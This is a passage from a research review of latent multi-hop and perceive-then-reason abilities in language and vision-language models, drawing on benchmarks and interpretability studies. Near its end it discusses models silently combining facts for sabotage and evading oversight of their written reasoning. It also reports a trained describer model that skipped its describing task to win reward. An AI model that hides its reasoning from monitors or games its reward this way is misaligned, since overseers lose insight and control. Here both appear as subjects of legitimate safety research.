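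Yang and colleagues also give reason to doubt that a benchmark has a single bottleneck. Their tests with stronger models, described earlier, measured how many of a model's errors better descriptions or better reasoning would correct. On MME, a general test of perception and cognition, better descriptions corrected 79% of Gemma 3 27B's errors and better reasoning corrected 51%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, better descriptions corrected 55% and better reasoning 70%. On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' wider point that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what makes it hard. The figures somewhat favour perception, because the repeated tries discussed earlier gave better descriptions up to four chances to succeed and better reasoning only two.

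### Perfect recognition, but no tracking

In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney (2026) measured recognition separately and reached nearly the opposite diagnosis from Wang and colleagues. In their shell game, a ball starts under one of three cups. Ten pictures each show two cups changing places, and the model has to work out where the ball ends up. A text version replaces each picture with a phrase such as "1 swap 3". In a cascade version, the model first turns each picture into a phrase and then solves the game from the phrases. The models could reason step by step in all conditions, and each played 500 games. Chance accuracy is 33%.

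| Model | Recognising a swap | Tracking from text | Tracking from pictures | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98.2% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 66.2% | 33.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 56.8% | 30.4% | 58.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 97.4% | 35.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 100% | 100% | 38.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 94.8% | 32.4% | 91.8% |

The models recognise every swap, and most of them track swaps well in text, but from pictures they do no better than guessing, or barely better. Turning the pictures into text brings their scores almost exactly back to the level for text. Cohen and Mooney conclude that reasoning over images, not perception, limits the models. Wang and colleagues saw a gain from the same kind of change and attributed it to perception. The measured recognition score makes Cohen and Mooney's explanation more convincing for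 their task. But if the models classified the pictures one at a time, they might still confuse them when given ten together, which would be a failure of perception in Wang and colleagues' sense.

The models failed even though they had room to write out their steps, so this was not a failure to recognise and reason in one pass. GPT-4o could have written a line such as "cups 1 and 3 swap" for each picture and then followed the ball, which is all the cascade makes it do. Instructing it to do this in one response would show whether the cascade's separate requests matter.

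When Cohen and Mooney tested models without written reasoning, the result was different. Nine models scored between 31% and 38% from pictures, and between 31% and 35% from text, where there was nothing to recognise visually. They couldn't follow ten swaps without writing in either format. The second premise of the opening argument, that the model can do the inference step alone, is therefore false for direct answers on this task. A game with one or two swaps would be a better test, provided the models can solve it from text.

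The differences were smaller in chess. After ten moves shown as pictures, GPT-4o placed 83.4% of squares correctly with chain of thought, compared with 94.2% from text and 92.8% with the cascade. These figures look high because most pieces don't move in ten moves, so repeating the starting position scores 74.9%. GPT-4o recognised only 92.9% of the moves, so some of its errors come from misreading the pictures.

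Reasoning models have mostly closed the gap between pictures and text in the shell game. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the ball perfectly from pictures in 100 games, and GPT-5.2 got 99 right, so a two-step prompt could hardly improve their scores. With the same pictures, o3 scored only 63% and o4-mini 33%, though both were perfect from text. In games of 20 swaps, every model tested at that length except Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than guessing.

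Cohen and Mooney also trained Gemma 3 4B on the game with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Training on pictures raised its score from 32.8% to 90.4%, so a small model can learn to track swaps from pictures. Training on text raised its text score from 37.6% to 92.2% but left it at chance on pictures.

### Evidence that a model writes down and then ignores

Writing down the recognised facts solved the problem in the shell game, but *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it often doesn't. The researchers asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs that contain several cars of different colours. A good reply would list the cars or ask which one the user meant. With a plain prompt, five recent models gave a single confident answer to between 96% and 100% of such questions about photographs from COCO,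 a large public collection.

Dai and colleagues then used a recognise-then-reason prompt, which asked the models to list the visible candidates before answering. The share of acceptable replies rose for every model, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Plain prompt | List candidates first | Inspect, judge, decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 45.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 91% |
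| GLM-4.6V | 0% | 37% | 87% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0% | 15% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 89% | 89% |

In many of the middle-column failures, a model listed several cars and then gave the colour of one of them. The relevant fact was already in the model's response, so an inability to carry that fact from one step to the next within a pass can't explain these failures.

The last column adds markings on the image and a procedure in which the model inspects the candidates, judges whether only one fits, and then decides whether to answer, list them or ask. Dai and colleagues conclude that models perceive the evidence but don't let it constrain their decisions. Markings alone barely helped four of the five models, which partly supports this conclusion. But the procedure also tells the model that it may decline to pick one car, and a model that hasn't considered this option will answer confidently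 however well it perceives the image. Similarly, the models may not have considered a lawsuit at all in the case of the engineer's performance plan. Adding one sentence to a plain prompt, such as "If the question could refer to several things, say so", would help to separate the two explanations.

All the models still answered correctly at least 99% of the time on questions with only one possible referent, so they didn't simply become more cautious.

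Dai and colleagues also tested a general version of the procedure on other tasks, with mixed results. This version asks the model to extract what is visible, check what is relevant and commit to an answer. On 100 true-or-false claims about the positions of objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 44% to 87%, while Mistral's fell from 73% to 70%. Gemini's baseline was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have come from replacing a plain prompt that didn't suit it.

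On photographs of activities, where a model had to name the current stage of a process such as assembly, the general procedure scored 40.8% on average. The plain prompt scored 40.3%, and the best of five chain-of-thought prompts scored 46.6%. Choosing the best of five slightly favours chain of thought, but on this evidence prescribing the order of the steps was no better than letting the models reason freely. Accuracy rose to 73.4% only when the experimenters also gave the model a large hint, telling it which two neighbouring stages to distinguish and what to look for.

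### The same evidence in one prompt or in stages

*Visual Search Augmented Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Attribute Value Extraction from Product Videos* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares staged and unstaged prompts that contain the same evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B filled in details such as a product's material, pattern and closure, using video frames, captions, a transcript of the speech, and information about similar-looking products from a database. The study scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of proposed values that are right with the share of right values that the model finds.

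The model scored 46.5% when it received everything in one prompt. It scored 58.5% in the staged version, where it first reasoned from the frames alone and then revised that reasoning with the captions, transcript and similar products. Wu and colleagues attribute the 12-point difference solely to the staging. They suggest that a model given all the evidence at once is misled by details of the similar products, and that an initial judgment from the frames protects against this.

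Their other results complicate this. The flat prompt did slightly worse than one with only the frames and the similar products, which scored 48.3%, so putting more evidence in one prompt does seem to have hurt. But adding only the staged reasoning to a prompt with just the frames barely changed the score, from 33.4% to 33.5%. If separating recognition from inference were enough to help, we should see some gain there. Without the similar products, the full system still scored 49.3% when it had the captions and transcript. Staging seems to help because the model can weigh a first impression against other evidence, not because it can't see and reason at once.

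The staged version also produced more text than the flat prompt, and Wu and colleagues didn't test filler text or an irrelevant first stage, so some of the 12-point gain could come from extra computation. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because they adjusted the figures in this comparison to match their main results. The baseline score is 33.4% here, but elsewhere they report a raw score of 28.0%.

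Staging didn't always produce the right answer. For an organiser sleeve made by Cocoon, the plain prompt got the brand right but the material, pattern and closure wrong. The full system corrected the material to nylon and the pattern to solid, but it gave the closure as a zip instead of a magnetic flap because the speaker in the video mentions zipped compartments.

### Gains from a better solver

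Some of the largest recent gains come from systems that change the solver as well as the prompt. In *Vis2State*, Jin, Liu and Qian (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash write down the state of a visual puzzle, such as the positions of the walls, player, boxes and goals, and then write a program to solve the puzzle from that record alone, without the image. This raised accuracy over chain of thought by 8.1 to 15.5 points on four benchmarks. Accuracy on mazes rose from 41% to 100%.

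So even a model that can write up to 65,536 tokens in a single call may benefit from an explicit record of what it sees. But we can't attribute the gain to the written record alone, because the program can search a maze without error, and the model could also crop the image, measure colours and revise its record after a mistake. Since the model could reason at length in both conditions, the comparison doesn't test what it can do in one pass.

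*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the solver with a different language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the image and offered a tentative solution, and the text-only Qwen3-8B gave the final answer. Together they scored about 7 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, averaged over seven benchmarks. Qwen3-8B is a newer model trained to reason, so this gain does not isolate the benefit of separating the two steps.

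They also trained the describing model, rewarding it whenever the solver got the right answer from its description. During training, the describing model began to solve the problems itself and stopped describing the images, so they added a penalty for responses that contained no description. Tuning a describing prompt for final accuracy carries a similar risk, because the descriptions that score best may already contain the answer.

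## Results with facts recalled from memory or read in text

Text-only experiments test how models use stored facts, such as the glacier's country, without the complications of images. Depending on the experiment, the model either recalls every fact from its training or finds the facts in a passage.

### Chains of remembered facts

Greenblatt's n-hop dataset has questions of two, three and four hops. One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union is the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state to join, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera" ("to the stars through difficulties"). The models had to answer immediately, without writing "34" or "Kansas". Greenblatt reported the results in January 2026, with and without a count to 300 as filler.

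| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 (2023) correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. The three-hop score is no better than guessing. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

Written reasoning removes nearly all of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the questions right when it could reason first, and more than 95% at every number of hops. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Opus 4, so reasoning in writing raised its two-hop accuracy by more than 60 points. Greenblatt didn't prescribe the steps, so the gain comes from free chain of thought, but there is little to write on these questions except the intermediate facts.

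A two-hop question needs one join between facts, a three-hop question needs two, and a four-hop question needs three. If Gemini 3 Pro has a 60% chance of making each join with filler, and the joins are independent, it should get 36% of the three-hop questions right. It got 34%. Without filler, the same calculation gives 21%, and the model got 18%. For four hops with filler, the calculation gives 22%, but accuracy was at or near chance. The comparison is rough because questions with more hops also use different facts. Still, it suggests that the model fails at four hops for some reason other than the added risk of error from each join. It may run out of layers.

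Success depends on the particular facts as well as the length of the chain. Gemini 3 Pro got the selenium question right but failed when the element was rhodium (element 45, so Utah) or cadmium (48, so Arizona). The three questions have the same structure, so a failure on the rhodium question doesn't show that the model can't follow such a chain.

Much of the difficulty comes from having to look up one fact after another. Greenblatt also asked models to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which a person died. A model can recall both numbers at the same time. With repeats or filler, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. In a harder version, models had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. This adds only one lookup, but it can't start until the model has the sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7.3% and Gemini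 3 Pro's to 36.0%.

Chains are much easier to follow when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. With tables, each hop requires only exact string matching. Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for three or four dependent steps this simple, and its difficulty with the original questions must come largely from recalling the facts.

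### Facts that a model learned separately

Earlier studies disagreed about how well models combine remembered facts, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the failures as unstable across domains and settings. One reason may be that researchers usually don't know whether the two facts appeared together in a model's training data. Balesni and colleagues controlled this by inventing facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay's birthplace is a city called Showing. They taught these facts to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, by fine-tuning, which is further training on new material.

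There were 693 such sets of three names. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so the models had many examples of the task. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts. They then recalled those facts almost perfectly and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could reason in writing, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. For two of the models, the researchers could also measure the probability each model assigned to the right answer, which was about the same as for an answer taken at random from another question.

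Storing the two facts in the wrong order in its layers may contribute to the model's failure, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause. If it were, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Llama 3 also still failed when the researchers forced it to store the two kinds of fact in the right order.

The results were better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weak evidence that the model combines facts, because a model that reads both together can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. Success with the facts in the prompt is stronger evidence, because Llama 3 8B had no fine-tuning and had to find the right facts among those about ten other sets of names.

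Balesni and colleagues found the clearest success when they invented only one of the facts. They taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and then asked for the release year of her favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the taught facts and about 65% of the real facts needed for the second hop, so combining them perfectly would give about 64%. It scored roughly 20% when it answered immediately. The researchers argue that no shortcut could produce this result. Their overall conclusion seems safe, because a surname gives no clue to a favourite programming language. It may not hold for every question, though, because they also taught the model that she was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

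Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models learned 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added training text that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy rose to as much as 76% on two-hop questions about those people and stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else.

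The added text helped only if some of it gave the friend's details without the friend's name. Text that always named the friend left accuracy at about 2%, even though it spelled out the connection. This suggests that the models memorised direct links between a person and their friend's details. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the models did not learn a reusable method of combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% throughout.

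Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its original training text already combined facts about that person. The fictional Nadia is a counterexample, because she appeared only in sentences that stated a single fact. The bridge entity may matter more than the person. Real texts often mention Scala in order to give another fact, such as who created it, but no text used the friends of Karmim and colleagues' unexposed people in that way. This would also fit Yang and colleagues' finding that models combine facts far more often through a country than through a year. Model size may also matter, since Llama 3 8B has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest model that Karmim and colleagues trained.

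Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, directly tested the role of the bridge entity by asking two-hop questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, answered almost none of them, and an existing looped design did no better. Zhang and Chen then built a looped model that passes the bridge entity to its second loop in the same form as an input token. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three variants answered nearly all the questions.

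So a network can combine facts through an unfamiliar bridge entity without writing anything down. But developers train language models to predict every token, and when Zhang and Chen trained a model this way, its accuracy on the same questions rose and then declined. It still recalled both facts during the decline. Such a failure therefore depends on the training objective as well as the design.

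### Two hops through seven sentences

Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of text. The test passage gives three people's birth years, then matches each of three other people to one of the first three by birth year. For example, it might state that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

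Only the 8B transformers scored clearly better than guessing, getting about 50% right. A model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score. When Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences, most of this advantage disappeared. The same models still recalled a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time at that length, so they could find information in the passage. Other wordings, answer formats and kinds of fact gave much the same result.

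This need not conflict with Opus 4.5's perfect scores on chains of tables. Allen-Zhu tested much less capable models, straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Greenblatt's prompts also included solved examples and repeated the tables. We can therefore infer little about leading models from Allen-Zhu's result, but it shows how late the skill appears in ordinary training, even in models that can already find a stated fact almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu recommends putting reasoning examples into training data early, arguing that later training tends to sharpen skills a model already has.

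### Working out who saw what

In stories about what people believe, recognising the relevant facts can itself require reasoning. Suppose Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves the front yard, and Owen then moves the radish to a bottle. To say where Liam will look for it, a model has to work out that Liam didn't see the move and then infer that he still believes the radish is in the crate. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs theory of mind, and a question like this one tests understanding of false beliefs.

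Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested the two steps separately on eight models of the time. On average, the models correctly identified who had perceived an event for 78.1% of the sentences in ToMi, a set of stories, and 92.6% of the utterances in FANToM, a set of conversations. The researchers then gave the models a correct list of who perceived what (an oracle facts condition), which should have made the questions easy. The table gives accuracy on false-belief questions about the ToMi stories.

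| Model | Plain question | With a correct list of who saw what | With only the events the character saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 72.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3% | 32.0% | 98.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7% | 60.7% | 97.0% |

The list helped little, and it made Llama 3 much worse. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to infer beliefs from perceptions, and in particular to ignore what the character doesn't know. In the last column, a simple program used the correct list to delete every event the character had missed. The high scores there don't show that the models can make the inference, because the program did most of it for them. With only the events Liam knew about left, the models just had to say where the radish was.

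The figures for conversations exaggerate the contrast between the two steps, because the models earned credit for perception one utterance at a time but earned credit for belief only when they answered five kinds of question about the same information correctly. GPT-4o scored 1.7% on false beliefs by that standard, and 52.5% in a later study that marked each question separately.

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shows that the way a prompt states the recognised fact can greatly affect accuracy. When Jeon and Lee inserted a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character had missed, accuracy on false beliefs rose substantially and accuracy on true beliefs didn't fall. The phrase gives the same information as Jung and colleagues' list, but attaches it to the event the model has to ignore.

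Jeon and Lee then had models write down what the character does and doesn't know before answering. This raised GPT-4o's score on the false-belief questions about conversations from 52.5% to 91.5%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it to 76.8%, so most of the gain came from writing out any reasoning before answering. The instruction was also a hint that the character's ignorance matters, which may explain some of the rest.

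Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a more extreme contrast in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test uses two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in a grocery item. The model answers separate questions about what the character knows, what the character will do, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. It got 99.4% of the knowledge questions right, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the reasonableness questions.

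Each question had two possible answers, so we'd expect a model that had no idea how to connect knowledge with behaviour to guess and score about 50%. The model scored 28.9% on the behaviour questions, so it usually preferred the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted what someone with full information would do. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, so it must have failed partly because it didn't use a fact that it could easily recognise when asked.

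Solved examples raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its reasonableness score to 14.0%. On another benchmark, where characters' mental states change over time, the researchers gave the models correct tables of those states. Llama's overall accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 35.7% to 42.2%, so recognition can't be the main obstacle there. Saxena and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and leave open whether larger models have the same gap.

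### Choosing between rules

To answer real questions, a model often has to decide which of several known rules applies. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) took Korean exam questions and wrote new ones that need the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. In the easier kind, one rule is relevant and the model has to judge whether the case meets its condition. In the harder kind, two or more rules seem to fit, such as a general rule and an exception, and the model has to decide which one applies. The researchers tested eight models on the benchmark's 287 questions.

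They also supplied the necessary knowledge in the prompt. With it, every model except Aya Expanse 32B got at least 83.3% of the easier questions right. On the harder ones, scores ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the rules relate to each other raised every model's score on the harder questions by 2.9 to 15.3 points. All the models except Aya could reason before answering, so these results don't measure what a model can do in one pass. They show that a model can still make many errors when the prompt only helps it recall the right facts, even if it has room to write.

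Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors that three Korean models made on 30 original questions and on the easier and harder variants they had written of each. The share of errors that came from misapplying knowledge rose from 37.3% on the originals to 60.0% on the easier variants and 76.9% on the harder ones. GPT-5.4 did the sorting. The questions were not a neutral sample, because the researchers started from questions that at least two of the three models had got wrong and kept a variant only if a weaker model failed it. These choices make it hard to compare the shares precisely, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

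The strongest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, did no worse on the harder questions. Without any supplied knowledge, it scored 91.0% on the easier ones and 92.3% on the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 92.3% to 81.8%, and Solar Open, one of the Korean models, fell from 41.0% to 28.2%.

### How long such limits last

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two questions for testing this by 2026. The first was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. The second was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without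 it, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong.

In Subramani's tests in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could do much more hidden sequential reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Subramani thinks it can probably do much more than most or all other models too. The tests were informal and had no error bars, so they don't give a rate comparable to Greenblatt's percentages. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, and 100% with filler. Multiplication doesn't require remembered facts about the world, so this result doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would do on the n-hop questions.

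Opus 4.5 is newer than Opus 4 but did worse on the n-hop questions, so we can't predict a model's score from its release date. A limit may move to longer chains rather than disappear. Allen-Zhu expects that a training run large enough to teach a model two hops would still leave it unable to do three.

The general claim that language models can't combine two remembered facts in one pass is false, and narrower versions may be out of date within a year. A useful claim should specify the model, the prompt, the number of hops and the kind of facts. Anyone who relies on a limit like this, for instance because it forces a model to write down its plans, has to measure it again for each new model.

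Tests that use unrelated facts may also underestimate how well a model could silently combine the facts it would need for sabotage. Greenblatt expects those facts to be much more closely associated with each other than an element and a Nobel laureate, which would make them easier to combine. Balesni and colleagues suggest giving models whole tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also moves away from trivia, using 43 benchmarks from various fields to estimate how long a task models can complete with no written reasoning.

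## What happens inside the model when both steps share one pass

Accuracy figures can show that a model fails to combine two facts, but not where in its layers it fails. To find out, researchers read and alter the lists of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. Much of this work builds on an account of how a model recalls a single fact.

### How a model recalls one fact

In each layer, attention copies information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position alone. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They found three stages:

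1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the last token of the subject's name, so the position of "Music" comes to hold a lot of information about the company.
2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the last position in the sentence, where the model will produce its answer.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject.

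To see the enrichment, the researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token, converting the numbers there into words as the model does after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2's 40th layer (of 48) included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. To test the transfer, they stopped the last position from reading the subject's tokens over a run of middle-to-upper layers, and the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Attention extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions, so models must have other routes as well.

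Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that the early MLPs were important for recall in GPT and Llama models, but that the early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models. One of their tests of the Qwen models conflicted with the others, so the exact roles of the attention layers and MLPs in those models are uncertain. Both studies found that recall starts in the early layers, which is the important point for a two-step question.

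### Why a late recognition misses the lookup

A hypothetical 32-layer model enriches names in layers 1 to 12 and extracts answers in layers 22 to 28. If a user types "Which country is the Perito Moreno glacier in?", the last token of the name holds information about Patagonia, ice and Argentina by layer 12. The model later extracts Argentina at the answer position.

Now suppose the user shows the photograph instead, and the model identifies the glacier only at layer 20. Layers 1 to 12 have already run on numbers that did not yet represent the Perito Moreno glacier, so they added nothing about Argentina. The upper layers can pass the glacier's identity to the answer position, but they have no country to extract. Unless a later layer also stores the glacier's country, the model's answer will be a guess.

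Extra passes don't solve this by themselves. When the model writes an opening bracket, it runs all 32 layers again, but only on the new token. At each layer, the new position can read only what the earlier positions held at that same layer. At layer 12, it therefore reads the photograph's representation from before recognition, however many brackets the model writes. If the model instead writes "Perito Moreno glacier", the name enters at layer 1 as ordinary text, and the early layers add related information to it as if the user had typed it.

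### Testing the explanation on vision-language models

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether real models fail in this way. They took photographs from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about the main thing in each. A vision-language model first had to name that thing. The researchers discarded images that the model misnamed and continued until each model had 1,000 usable questions. They then compared each model's answers with those of its text-only counterpart, usually the language model it was built from, which was given the name in words.

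Of the 14 vision-language models, 11 recalled facts less accurately than their counterparts. The four LLaVA models and Pixtral-Large lost 11 to 18 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 questions. The other six lost 2 to 5 points, and the smallest of these losses could be noise. Two Gemma 3 models lost nothing, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did 4 points better than its counterpart.

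Late recognition is one possible reason for a loss. Another is that the LLaVA developers trained the language model further when they connected it to images, which may have made it forget some facts. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking the vision-language model itself the question in words. They instead looked inside five of the models: three LLaVA models with large losses, and Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing.

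They first located the layers that each model relied on. They added noise to the tokens that identify the subject (the name in the text-only model, the image in the vision-language model) and estimated how far the undisturbed output of each part of each layer would restore the original prediction. All the text-only models relied on the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position, which fits the account by Geva and colleagues. Gemma and Qwen relied on the same two places when given an image, but the LLaVA models relied only on the middle-to-late layers at the last position.

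Next, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to find out what information these contain. Each layer had its own probe, which had to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well at every layer. We'd expect this pattern if LLaVA models recognise things too late. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, and these probes tested broad classes of object, not individual landmarks such as the glacier.

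Activation patching gives stronger evidence about causes because it changes the computation. The experimenter replaces numbers inside a model with numbers saved from another run and checks whether the answer changes. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues selected 100 questions that it got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. They saved the outputs of the counterpart's early MLPs at the name and inserted them into the early layers of the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average.

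Two baselines corrected fewer errors. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and copying the LLaVA model's own later image representations back into earlier layers corrected 13%. So the early layers' contribution seems to be part of what the LLaVA models lack. But the comparison favours the main method, which inserted the outputs where it estimated they would push the model furthest towards the counterpart's answer, and on these questions that answer was always right. The main method also left about two thirds of the errors uncorrected, so late recognition may not be the only problem.

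### What writing the name recovered

If late recognition is the problem, having the model write the name down should help. Venhoff and colleagues reran the whole test with a chain-of-thought prompt. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Name in text, direct | Image, direct | Name in text, chain of thought | Image, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-Large | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
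| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Pixtral-Large's results fit the explanation well. Written reasoning raised its accuracy by 15 points on images but only 4 on text, nearly closing the gap between them. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, written reasoning closed about half of the gap.

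The other rows fit less well. According to the probes, LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises images late, yet writing didn't help it. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to less structured responses, which is plausible for a small model from 2023. The probes also indicate that Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognises images early, and it had almost no gap to close, but it gained as much as Pixtral-Large. Writing must have helped it in some other way, perhaps by giving it room to recall related facts or by making it look more closely at the photograph. We therefore can't infer late recognition from a gain alone.

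### The bridge entity in text

A two-hop question in text has the same structure, with a description in place of the photograph. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity inside three sizes of Llama 2, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

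To test the first hop, researchers used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie" was more probable inside the model when the prompt named "Superstition" than when it named another song, such as "Thriller". It was in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second hop, they strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

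This evidence is modest because any increase counted, however small. The results also varied widely between kinds of question, and for up to 23% of the kinds tested, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second, so they seem to get better at identifying the bridge entity but not at using it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured when each hop happens. They took the model's internal numbers from one position and layer, inserted them into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what they represent, and checked what it wrote. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the numbers at "Imagine" might produce a description of John Lennon.

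When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 9 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last position around layer 13 or 14. When the model got both facts right separately but the combined question wrong, the averages were about 12 and 17, which suggests that the first hop finished too late. But in two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed questions than in the successful ones. For some models, the method found the bridge entity in only about half of the cases, and we don't know when it appeared in the rest.

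Biran and colleagues then took the numbers from a later layer, inserted them at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue, so that the numbers went through some layers again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. But a question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. Some may have succeeded by luck, so the figures are best read as an upper estimate of how often going through the layers again would help.

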